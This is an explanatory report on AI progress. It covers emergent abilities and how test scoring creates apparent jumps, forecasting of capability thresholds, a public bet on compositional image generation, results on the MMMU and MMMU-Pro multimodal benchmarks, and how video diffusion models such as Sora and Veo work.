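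Multiple-choice tests have a threshold too. A model gets full marks only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. On a two-option question, its score therefore stays at zero as that probability rises from 30% to 49%, then jumps to full marks at 51%. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

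They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that had supplied many of the reported examples of emergent abilities. More than 92% of those reported on BIG-Bench appeared under just two measures, exact match and multiple choice. That figure would be more informative with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those measures, since widely used measures will produce many of the jumps anyway. Rescoring the same outputs is better evidence because only the scoring changes.

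### Why a jump in the score can still matter

Jason Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people usually want exact answers. If someone asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but neither is useful. Partial credit can also be misleading. If the right answer is 8,350, a reply of 1,350 has three of the four digits right but is off by 7,000.

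The same applies to harmful tasks. A ten-step break-in to a company's network fails if the attacker gets stuck at step nine, so the company's risk depends on the last column of the table. A model that improves from 80% to 95% per step becomes more than five times as likely to complete the break-in. An attacker who can retry unnoticed benefits even earlier, because ten independent attempts at 80% per step give about a 68% chance of at least one success.

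*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model with per-step accuracy p can complete a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps half the time. A model that is right 99% of the time per step can manage about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can manage about 693. The two would score almost the same on a short test. This is one way the time horizon can grow quickly while scores on short questions hardly move.

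They then gave models a long but easy job: looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but without reasoning first, the best open model they tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones, so errors were not independent. Reasoning models did not show this effect, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in one go. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to real tasks, though the general point about length still holds.

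If a jump comes only from the scoring, safety testers could see it coming by measuring progress on the individual steps. The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher until they clear a one-metre hurdle. Height is the obvious thing to measure in that case, but for many real tasks nobody knows how to break the work into measurable parts until someone has done it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also doubts that testers can predict an all-or-nothing score from a smoother, related measure. It adds that one of the best ways to discover new abilities is to release a model and watch how people use it, but a dangerous ability found this way would already be available to users.

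### Jumps that remain under partial credit

Scoring methods don't explain every sudden jump in ability. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several tasks, including French–English translation and transliterating phonetic symbols, on which scores jumped even when answers could earn partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked MMLU performance during training with three measures, two of them continuous, and all three began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level.

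The MMLU jump may have more to do with format than with knowledge. A model has to know the subject and also answer in the required multiple-choice form. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the sudden rise mainly to models learning to answer in that form. A model that has learned a good deal of chemistry but doesn't reliably answer with a letter will score as if it knew none.

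Zhao and colleagues' main finding was that whether a network learns a skill can depend on luck. Training starts from random numbers, and a different random start, or seed, produces a slightly different model. The team trained small networks on addition from hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer numbers than those used in training. At many sizes, the networks split into one group that had learned to add long numbers and another that mostly had not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network size. The split remained when the team used a continuous measure.

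They found a similar split when they reset the last layer of a 0.5-billion-parameter language model 80 times and retrained it on news text and some MMLU questions. A model three times as large relearned the question format every time. Both sides were partly right, because each network either had the skill or did not, but the chance of having it changed smoothly. Developers can't afford to train their largest models hundreds of times, so a sudden jump between two generations could be partly luck.

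In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models for a cause. They studied ten copies each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. On a test of continuing a repeated sequence, the skill appeared abruptly and at a different point in training for each copy. Every copy of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smallest never did. The team then tested the role of attention, the part of a language model that controls which earlier tokens it draws on at each step. When they took the attention patterns from just after the jump and inserted them into the model from just before it, most of the skill appeared early. So for this kind of skill, something in the network does change quickly. But the largest of these models has 410 million parameters, and copying a sequence is far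 simpler than a dangerous task such as planning a cyberattack.

### Predicting thresholds in advance

In practice, a sudden jump in ability that someone can predict is much less worrying than a gradual rise that nobody is measuring. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li said that the mirage paper did not explain how to predict which measures would show a jump, or when.

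*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Of the rest, some improved suddenly, some had scores too noisy to show a trend, and some got worse as models improved. Small differences in the set-up could also change the pattern. Scores on one test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study but went up and down in another.

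*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, even if they differ in size and design. A developer can therefore forecast the next model's loss and infer its abilities from an existing model with the same loss and training data. If no such model exists yet, the developer can't use the forecast to work out what the next model will be able to do.

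*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to predict when a skill will appear. The researchers took models that were still guessing on a task and trained them further on examples of it. This made the skill appear in weaker models, and the more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to almost no examples to estimate where the skill would appear without extra training. In the best cases, this worked for models trained with four times as much computation as the ones they had tested. PaLM needed roughly ten times as much computation to go from failing Word in Context to passing it, so even the best case would not have covered that step.

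Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when a skill would appear within a single training run. The skill was again copying a sequence from earlier in the text, which depends on a simpler attention pattern that forms first. In 30 small networks, the simpler pattern appeared about 975 training steps before the skill, a lead of roughly 15% of the training run. Howe set the forecasting rule before applying it to new networks. In two tests, the skill appeared within the predicted window in 10 of 10 runs and 9 of 10 runs.

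Howe also tried to make the rule fail by designing an artificial language in which the simpler pattern was useful on its own. The rule then gave a warning in all ten runs where the skill could never develop. Adding a second signal removed these false alarms. The method requires researchers to know in advance which internal pattern comes before the skill, and nobody knows this for most of the abilities that people worry about. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still says that sudden transitions prevent researchers from extrapolating individual abilities.

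Forecasting is easier once models have begun to score above chance. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used release dates to predict a general ability score, and used that score to predict benchmark scores. On past data for leading models, their best method was typically off by about eight percentage points. That is accurate enough for planning, but the method relies on scores that have already started to rise.

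Some surprises appear because more people use a model, even though the model hasn't changed. If a model gives dangerous help in one of every million conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations will almost certainly miss it, but it will almost certainly happen in a service that handles ten million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates such risks by measuring how likely a model is to misbehave on each test question and extending the pattern to far more questions than anyone could test. The forecast depends on the test questions resembling what users later ask.

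### The bet on five pictures

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander and a commenter called Vitor made a public bet on a similar question about image generators. DALL-E 2, which had just come out, could draw almost anything but often failed to arrange the parts of a scene as requested. When asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it, it drew the right shapes and colours in the wrong positions.

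Alexander expected a slightly better language model to fix most of this within months. Vitor thought the failure showed that such systems had no internal model of the world, and called the problem "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. They bet $100 on whether the best image generator of 1 June 2025 could draw these scenes:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
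- an oil painting, set in a factory, of a man looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space who is holding a fox, with lipstick on the fox
- pixel art of a farmer inside a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands

The model would make ten images for each prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if at least one was right in every detail. Alexander needed three successes. If the two bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide. Because some image generators refused to draw people, robots could take their place. Alexander later collected the results in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

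| Date | Model | Score | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0/5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1/5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2/5 | Surge AI |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3/5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5/5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

Readers disputed the second row. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander had counted three successes for Google's Imagen and declared victory. Surge AI, a company that pays people to rate AI output, then asked ten of its raters to check. They clearly accepted only the cat picture. They split five to five on whether the thing near the llama's tail was a bell. None of them thought the robot looked like a farmer or was inside a cathedral, and most of the basketballs were orange.

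DALL-E 3 succeeded with the cat and the farmer, but it left out the raven's key and the llama's bell. It drew the fox with lipstick, though the astronaut wasn't quite holding the fox. Graders still disagreed. Alexander scored Imagen 3 at three out of five because he saw no lipstick on the fox, while another grader accepted the fox and gave the model four. The bet was over in September 2022 by Alexander's first count, but still open 16 months later by Surge AI's stricter standard. That difference is large enough to change whether progress looks fast or slow.

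The pass mark also worked like the all-or-nothing scores described above, so a gradual gain in accuracy per image could turn an almost certain loss into an almost certain win. Suppose a model gets every detail right in 2% of its images, and all five prompts are equally hard. With ten tries per prompt, it has an 18% chance of passing each one and about a 5% chance of winning the bet. If it gets 10% of its images right, its chance of winning is 77%, and at 20% it is 99%.

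GPT-4o did far better than the bet required. Alexander reports that all five of its pictures were correct on the first try, though Gwern accepted the basketball as red only after allowing for the picture's yellow tint. A model that got half its images right would get five in a row only about 3% of the time, so GPT-4o's real success rate on these prompts was probably well above half.

Forecasters had expected Alexander to win sooner. Prediction market users put the chance that Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, would declare him the winner in 2023 at 62%. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), the 85 forecasters reached 90%. Neither group got the result it expected, whereas forecasters in the same period had mostly underestimated how fast language models would improve. The error was partly understandable, because Alexander had already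 counted three successes and the outcome depended on one strict judge. Alexander's own first guess of a few months was also too early, but he still won within the three-year deadline.

### What the five prompts leave open

Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that AI had mastered composition. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he points out that the five prompts had been public for three years and could have ended up in training data. A developer could also have fixed those particular failures without solving the general problem, so a fair test would use new prompts.

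Marcus tried some prompts on GPT-4o. In one, he requested five characters in a row on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed in all four attempts. In the first, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. But the model succeeded with a new prompt, set in a nightclub, in which a red basketball had to rest on a blue frisbee that a scientist was holding. DALL-E 2 would probably have got this wrong. Memorising the five public prompts would not explain that success, and Marcus himself called GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2.

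His stage prompt is also a different kind of test, because most of its details contradict nearly every photograph, in which dogs have four legs and bicycles have wheels. A model could be good at arranging ordinary objects and still give a dog the usual four legs. The bet included few details like these, apart from the lipstick and the top hat.

Alexander himself found a prompt that GPT-4o couldn't get quite right. He asked for a fox wearing lipstick and reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, with a red basketball under one arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth. These details came mostly from prompts that the model had just drawn correctly. The ten-step formula suggests one reason. If a model gets each detail right 90% of the time, it draws a scene with five details correctly 59% of the time and a scene with ten only 35%. Alexander compared the model to a person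 trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, and expected the problem to go away when models could draw part of a picture, check it against the request and continue.

Marcus thinks the limits lie in language models themselves. He predicted that failures of composition would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, which is still a year away. He did not define "easy", so people could disagree about the result, as Alexander and Surge AI did in 2022.

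## 2023 to 2025: Models learn to answer exam questions about images

The image generators in Alexander's bet turned words into pictures. Exam questions about diagrams require the reverse, taking in a picture and answering in words. In late 2023, *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on thousands of such questions at university level, and it got about 56% right. Two years later the best models were close to the best students who had taken the test, though how close depends on who ran the test and which version of it they used.

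### How an image enters a language model

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and does all its further calculation on these vectors. The model can process a picture alongside text if something converts the picture into vectors of the same length.

In most open models, software first cuts the image into small squares called patches. An image of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into squares 14 pixels wide, gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. A separate neural network, the image encoder, then turns each patch into a vector that also reflects the patches around it. Developers often train the encoder beforehand on pictures and captions from the web, so its vectors already capture the sort of thing a caption mentions, such as a dog or a bar chart. Finally, a small added component maps each patch vector v to a vector t of the length that the language model expects. In the simplest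 design, this is a multiplication by a grid of learned numbers W:

t = Wv

The mapped vectors go into the same sequence as the word vectors, and the language model processes them together. If the question mentions "the resistor on the left", the model can use the image patches that show it.

Designs vary among the open models that Yue and colleagues tested. MiniGPT-4 uses a simple mapping like this one, while Fuyu has no separate encoder and maps the raw patches directly. BLIP-2 leaves both networks unchanged and trains only a small bridge between them. The leading companies publish little about their designs, which may differ from all of these.

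Small details can disappear before an image reaches the language model. A pressure gauge in the corner of a factory photo might cover only four patches, and if the software shrinks the photo first, the numbers on the dial may become illegible.

### What MMMU asks and how people scored

To calculate a voltage in one MMMU question, a model has to read two supply voltages and two resistances off a diagram of a transistor circuit. Dividing 5 volts by 4 kilo-ohms gives a current of 1.25 milliamps. That current causes a 6.25-volt drop across the other resistor, which leaves 3.75 of the 10 volts supplied. A model that applies the physics correctly but misreads one label will get the wrong answer.

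The test has about 11,500 questions in 30 subjects, from music to clinical medicine, and 94% of them are multiple choice. The team chose subjects that often use images and left out law and linguistics, where it could not find enough suitable questions. More than 50 university students collected questions from textbooks and websites and wrote some themselves. To reduce contamination, the team advised the students to prefer questions whose answers appeared separately, such as at the back of the book. The students gathered about 13,000 questions, and the team removed duplicates and questions that were too easy.

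The team kept the answers to the 10,500 main test questions private for more than two years, then released them on 12 February 2026, according to the project's code page, *MMMU Benchmark*. High scores on those questions deserve more suspicion if the model was trained after that date.

For the human baseline, 90 final-year students, three per subject, answered a separate set of 900 questions. They could use their textbooks but not the internet. Yue and colleagues report scores of 76.2% for the worst students, 82.6% for the middle ones and 88.6% for the best. Each student answered only 30 of the questions, and the 88.6% appears to combine the scores of the best student in each subject.

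If so, luck could explain much of the difference between those figures. Suppose all three students in a subject would get 82.6% right in the long run. On 30 questions, their scores would typically vary by about seven percentage points. The best of three would average about 88% and the worst about 77%, which are close to the reported figures. Luck matters somewhat less because the students answered the same questions, but 82.6% is still the better guide to how a final-year student with a textbook performs.

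GPT-4V scored 56.8% on the questions the students answered and 55.7% on the main test, where random guessing gives about 24%. It got 76% of the easy questions right but only 31% of the hard ones. It also did much better in the humanities and social sciences (76%) than in technology and engineering (42%).

Experts examined 150 of GPT-4V's mistakes on MMMU and attributed 35% to misreading the picture, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. In one case, the model reasoned correctly about a set of drawings of aeroplane oxygen masks but chose the wrong drawing because it had mixed up their order. More than half the mistakes came from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning, so a model could improve a good deal on MMMU without getting better at reading images.

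### How MMMU-Pro made the test harder

Some MMMU questions could be answered without the picture. In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave four text-only models ten attempts at each question. A model passed a question if it was right more than five times, and the team dropped every question that at least three models passed.

The team took 60 of the remaining questions for each subject. Human experts, with help from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten. They also removed 70 questions, mostly because they had too little to do with their images, which left 1,730. Annotators then displayed each question on a screen, with varied fonts and backgrounds, and took a screenshot or photo of it. In this vision-only version, the model receives no typed question. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the scores on the ten-option and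 vision-only versions.

| Version of the questions | GPT-4o | Best human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original MMMU | 69.1% | 88.6% |
| Text-solvable questions removed, four options | 64.7% | 88.6% (estimated) |
| Ten options | 54.0% | 85.4% (estimated) |
| Ten options, question inside the image | 49.7% | 85.4% (estimated) |

GPT-4o's official score was therefore about 52%, 17 percentage points below its MMMU score. Across the models tested, scores fell by 16.8 to 26.9 points.

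The extra options lowered GPT-4o's score the most, partly because they make lucky guesses rarer. Random guessing scores 24.9% with four options and 12.8% with the longer lists. If GPT-4o could answer 53% of the questions and guessed the rest, it would score about 65% with four options and 59% with the longer lists. It scored 54% with the longer lists, so the drop in lucky guesses explains a little over half of the fall. GPT-4o probably also chose some of the new wrong answers because they were plausible.

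Trouble reading the text explains little of the further drop in the vision-only version. GPT-4o transcribed the text in the images with about 92% accuracy, and telling it to transcribe the question before answering changed its score by only 0.3 points.

Yue and colleagues estimated human scores on MMMU-Pro from the students' old answers rather than testing a new group. Where a student had left no detailed working, they replaced the answer with a random choice from the longer list. They also assumed that people would do equally well when the question was inside the image. That seems reasonable, but with human scores estimated this way, a gap of two or three points between a model and the best humans is too small to mean much.

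### What reasoning and image tools added

In 2024, models already did better on MMMU-Pro when they wrote out their reasoning. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason step by step raised its score on the ten-option version from 42.7% to 55.0%. GPT-4o gained about 14 points in technology and engineering but less than two in art and design, where questions require less calculation.

Reasoning models do this without being asked. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to find its own mistakes and change its approach when one isn't working. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 scored 78.2% on MMMU and called it the first model competitive with human experts. Its score was between those of the worst and middle groups of students. Reasoning models may also have sped up AI progress in general.

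LLM Reference's *MMMU Pro*, a collection of published scores, lists GPT-5 at 62.7% on MMMU-Pro without reasoning and 78.4% with it. The gain can be much smaller if the model also writes out its working when its reasoning mode is off. In its own *MMMU Pro*, the testing firm Vals AI tells every model to think step by step, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81.1% with its reasoning mode off and 83.0% with it on.

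Early reasoning models received an image once and then reasoned about it in words. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which could also edit the image as they reasoned. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes how they can crop, zoom in on and rotate it. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the new image is encoded the same way as the first. A gauge that covered four patches can then fill several hundred, if the original photo was sharp enough.

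In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads a photo of a notebook and asks what is written on it. o3 finds that the writing is upside down, rotates the photo, crops it to the text and reads it, all in about 20 seconds. The models can also run code. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools* describes how the model answered a question about energy consumption by searching the web, analysing the data in Python and drawing a chart.

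These tools help most when the answer depends on a small detail. OpenAI reported 95.7% on V*, a test of visual search. The gains on MMMU-Pro are modest. According to LLM Reference, a cropping tool raised one Anthropic model from 73.9% to 77.3%, and tools raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 83.0% to 84.6%. Most exam diagrams are probably large and clear enough that zooming in adds little. OpenAI also warned that the models sometimes made needless edits, misread images even after cropping them correctly, and could follow a different, incorrect line of reasoning when they tried the same question again.

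### Scores from 2024 to 2026 and why they disagree

Vals AI's figures are the easiest to compare over time because it ran models from several years under nearly the same conditions. GPT-4o's August 2024 version scored 64.0%. Of the models Vals AI tested, the best from 2024 was o1, at 77.4%, and the best from 2025 was Gemini 3 Flash, at 87.6%, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 87.5%. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.6%. Vals AI then stopped testing new models because the benchmark was saturated.

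Developers report considerably lower scores for the same models:

| Model | Developer's own test, no tools | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 88.8% |

A developer's figure is rarely the lower one. A likely cause is that Vals AI used the four-option questions, whereas the official score averages the two harder versions. In 2024 that choice alone raised GPT-4o's score by 13 points. LLM Reference instead attributes the difference to Vals AI's instruction to think step by step, but that is less likely because these models reason anyway. The gap is similar for Claude Fable 5, which Alibaba's Qwen team, a competitor, measured at 81.2% and Vals AI measured at 89.3%.

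The mix-up also affects the comparison with people. Stanford HAI compares the best human expert on MMMU with a model score of 88.2%, but that score is Vals AI's figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the four-option MMMU-Pro questions. Google's own figure for the model is 80.5%, which is about five points below the estimated 85.4% for the best humans on the official test and about level with the middle group's 80.8%.

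The latest results are higher. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89%. That page doesn't give the number of answer options, so these scores may not be comparable with either column above. The highest developer-reported score without tools on LLM Reference is 84.1%, which Moonshot reported in October for Kimi K3.1 Pro under the official rules. That is 32 points above GPT-4o's official score in 2024.

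Some low scores probably reflect problems with the test software more than the model's ability. Vals AI lists Qwen 3.5 Plus at 22.8%, slightly worse than random guessing, and the cheaper Qwen 3.5 Flash at 81.9%. The software may have failed to find the answers in Plus's replies, or cut the replies off too early.

### Faulty questions and a curve that flattens

Stanford HAI's range of 2% to 42% for invalid questions comes from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). The paper's figures are counts of faulty questions among the 50 most suspicious in each benchmark, not percentages. The 42 is for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where 84% of those 50 questions were faulty.

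The method assumes that a test measures one underlying ability. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty z, and the chance of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − z))

This is the Elo formula again, with the question as the opponent. If it holds, models that do better on the rest of the test should also do better on any given question. When strong models fail a question that weak ones get right, the answer key may be wrong. The researchers ranked questions by how far they departed from this pattern, and experts checked the top 50.

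Estimates of the share of faulty questions in the whole of GSM8K depend on what counts as a fault. Truong and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5%, and the labels they used mark 88 of 997 questions, or 9%, as ambiguous or having a wrong answer in the key. They also checked the first 100 questions for grading errors and found about 30 faulty, nearly all because of the grading software. For one question that asked for a total in dollars, the software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Developers can fix such errors without changing any questions.

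When most models score near the maximum, a few faulty questions can decide their ranking. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K among the models compared, but it ranked second after the questions were revised.

Faulty questions can also raise scores. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) counts a question as bad if it tests the wrong skill, for instance because a clue in the wording gives away the answer. The MMMU questions that text-only models could answer had this problem.

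All nine benchmarks in the Stanford HAI chart contain only text, so the chart gives no fault rate for MMMU. Experts who reviewed 150 of GPT-4V's mistakes blamed the question or the answer key in three cases (2%). Since GPT-4V got 44% of the test wrong, this suggests that about 1% of all questions were faulty, too few to keep scores from rising much above 90%. But three cases are a weak basis for an estimate, and the experts did not check the questions that GPT-4V got right.

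A better check would be to review the questions that today's best models miss. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that all 21 models got right. Reviewers found that 21 of the 40 needed revision or removal.

Steady progress looks like a slowdown when scores approach a test's maximum. In the table below, a model halves its errors on sound questions at each step, while 8% of the test's questions are so faulty that a correct answer gets no credit. The 8% figure is illustrative.

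| Correct on sound questions | Score on the whole test |
|---|---|
| 80% | 73.6% |
| 90% | 82.8% |
| 95% | 87.4% |
| 97.5% | 89.7% |

The gains shrink from nine points to about two, even though the model improves by the same proportion each time. Gains would shrink on a perfect test too, because no score can exceed 100%. The faulty questions lower the level where the curve flattens from 100% to 92%, which makes it look as if the models have reached their own limit.

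According to Vals AI, the best model's error rate fell from 12.4% to 9.4% between December 2025 and September 2026. That is a reduction of about a quarter if every question is sound, or about two-fifths of the avoidable errors if 5% of the questions are faulty in this way. Harder tests can show more clearly whether progress has slowed, and newer ones such as BabyVision also test basic visual skills that students taking a university exam are assumed to have.

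## 2024 and 2025: Video generation from Sora to Veo 3 and Sora 2

A video generator has to produce many images a second that are consistent with one another, so that a dog walking behind a lamp post comes out the other side as the same dog. In February 2024, OpenAI announced Sora, which could often do this in clips of up to a minute. Earlier work used formats such as four-second clips at 256 by 256 pixels, according to OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024). By late 2025, Google and OpenAI had both released models that also produced sound, but it was much less clear whether these models had learned how physical objects behave.

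### How a diffusion model makes a video

OpenAI's report omits the details of Sora's design, but *Wan* (2025) describes an open model that works similarly and includes specific figures. One of its standard clips has 81 frames of 1280 by 720 pixels and lasts about five seconds at 16 frames a second.

Each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue, so this clip contains about 224 million numbers. During training, a network called an encoder compresses them. It shrinks the height and width eightfold and, after the first frame, the time fourfold. The result is 21 time steps of 90 by 160 points, with 16 numbers per point, or 4.8 million numbers. Neighbouring pixels and successive frames are mostly alike, so a matching decoder can rebuild the clip with little visible loss.

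The software then cuts each time step into patches of two by two points. A patch covers a square 16 pixels wide over four frames, so it can record a small piece of movement. The number of patches is:

N = (1 + T/4) × H/16 × W/16

Here T is the number of frames after the first, and H and W are the height and width in pixels. For this clip, N is 21 × 45 × 80, or 75,600. Sora uses patches as a language model uses tokens. OpenAI treats an image as a video with one frame, so Sora can also learn from photographs. OpenAI controls the shape of a new video by arranging the patches in a wider or taller grid.

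Next, the training software mixes the compressed clip with random noise:

x_t = t × x_1 + (1 − t) × x_0

In this formula, x_1 is the clean clip, x_0 is pure noise, and t sets the mixture, from all noise at 0 to no noise at 1. The network receives the mixture, t and a written description of the clip, and has to predict x_1 − x_0, the direction from the noise to the clean clip. Suppose one number is 0.8 in the clean clip and −0.4 in the noise. At t = 0.25 the network receives −0.1 and should predict 1.2. Adding the remaining three-quarters of 1.2 to −0.1 gives 0.8, the clean value. Sora's network predicts the clean patches instead, but when the mixture and t are known, either prediction can be calculated from the other.

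The network is a transformer, the type used in language models. Its attention mechanism processes each patch using information from every other patch in the clip, including those in later frames. OpenAI's launch page, *Sora*, says that processing many frames at once keeps a subject the same when it briefly goes out of sight. A separate network turns the written description into a sequence of vectors, which the transformer uses in every layer.

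Video descriptions from the web are often too short for the network to learn much from them. OpenAI, for Sora, and Alibaba, for Wan, therefore trained captioning models to write detailed descriptions of the training videos. OpenAI also uses GPT to expand a user's short prompt into a long one before passing it to the video model.

To make a new clip, the software fills a grid of patches with noise, uses the network to predict the direction, moves a small step that way and repeats. One large step would produce a blur, because pure noise could turn into any clip that fits the description, and the prediction with the smallest expected error is roughly the average of all those clips. After a few small steps, the main shapes have settled and the network can fill in the details. The decoder then turns the finished patches into pixels.

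### Why longer clips cost so much

With full attention, the network compares every patch with every other, so N patches require about N² comparisons. Wan's five-second clip has 75,600 patches, which means about 5.7 billion comparisons per attention calculation. A clip of 161 frames, about twice as long, has 147,600 patches and needs about 21.8 billion comparisons, or 3.8 times as many. A minute of video at the same frame rate would need about 130 times as many as the five-second clip. Raising the resolution from 1280 by 720 pixels to 1920 by 1080 gives each frame 2.25 times as many pixels, so attention takes about five times as much computation.

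The rest of the network's work grows only in proportion to the number of patches, so attention takes a growing share of the total. According to *Radial Attention* (2025), five seconds of video at 720p (1280 by 720 pixels) takes about 115,000 patches in HunyuanVideo, another open model. *Sparse-vDiT* (2025) found that attention took 81% of that model's generation time at 120,000 patches. If doubling a clip's length quadruples attention time and doubles the rest, generation takes about 3.6 times as long.

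Many of the comparisons between patches contribute almost nothing, since a patch of sky in the first frame rarely affects how a shoe should look in the last. In *Faster Video Diffusion with Trainable Sparse Attention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Wan to pick out the groups of patches that matter and skip the rest. This cut generation time from 31 to 18 seconds with comparable quality. Generating a short clip and then extending it, which Sora could also do, saves computation too, but later frames may not match the opening once the model no longer has it as input.

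### Four releases compared

| Model | Clip length | Resolution | Sound | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical systems of 2023 | About 4 seconds | 256 × 256, sometimes enlarged afterwards | No | Objects appear from nowhere or move implausibly |
| Sora, February 2024 | Up to 60 seconds | Up to 1920 × 1080 | No | Glass shatters wrongly, bitten food stays whole |
| Veo 2, December 2024 | 8 seconds | 720p | No | Objects pass through walls |
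| Veo 3, May 2025 | 8 seconds | 720p | Yes | The camera or people move without being asked to |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | 10 seconds in the app | Not given at launch | Yes | The camera moves when the prompt says it shouldn't |

The dates are announcement dates. Google did not make Veo 2 generally available until April 2025, or Veo 3 until July. The lengths and resolutions for Veo are the settings that researchers at Google DeepMind used through the company's cloud service, so they may not be the models' limits.

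Clips did not get longer after Sora, but its one-minute videos were demonstrations. In February 2024, OpenAI gave access only to safety testers and some artists and filmmakers. It said the clips on its launch page were unedited output from the model, but did not say how many attempts each one took. The public Sora 2 app made ten-second clips, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Video Model Generates Audio and Has Its Own App* (2025). The expense of computing attention over longer clips is a likely reason for the shorter limit, since OpenAI planned to offer the app for free.

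Sound was the clearest advance. In October 2024, Meta's *Movie Gen* (2024) described one model that made clips of up to 16 seconds and another that added audio to them. Veo 3 supported audio from May 2025, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025). OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) advertised dialogue and sound effects synchronised with the picture. Users could also record a short video of themselves and then appear in generated scenes with their own face and voice.

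OpenAI said that Sora 2 followed the laws of physics better than earlier models did. If a basketball player missed a shot in an earlier model's clip, the ball might jump into the hoop anyway, because the model distorted events to match the prompt. In Sora 2, the ball rebounds off the backboard. OpenAI considers this important because a useful simulator has to show failures as well as successes. OpenAI chose its examples itself, and it admitted that the model made plenty of mistakes. It withdrew the Sora product in April 2026.

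### The claim that video models become world simulators

As early as its 2024 report, OpenAI called scaling up video models a promising path towards "general purpose simulators of the physical world". If that is right, better video is a sign of a wider ability to predict physical events, which robots could use for planning. Otherwise, it is little evidence of any ability beyond generating video.

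The report's evidence was behaviour that nobody had programmed. When the camera moved, people and scenery kept consistent positions in three-dimensional space. Objects often reappeared after being hidden. A painter's brushstrokes stayed on the canvas, and a man eating a burger could leave bite marks. When the prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora drew the game's world and controlled the player in a basic way. OpenAI attributed these behaviours to scale and showed sample clips that improved markedly with more training computation.

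The same report listed failures. Sora got the physics of shattering glass wrong, objects appeared spontaneously, and long clips lost coherence. Sora could show a bite mark in a burger, but the launch page warned that a bitten cookie might have no mark. The model had learned what eating often looks like, but it couldn't be relied on to predict what happens to the food.

A world model predicts how a scene will change, including in response to actions. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) explains that researchers traditionally built such models to work with an agent, which could try out actions in the model before taking them in reality. Sora instead generates a whole clip from a description. If an apple falls in the clip, the model may have predicted the fall from the apple being unsupported, or the prompt may have described it.

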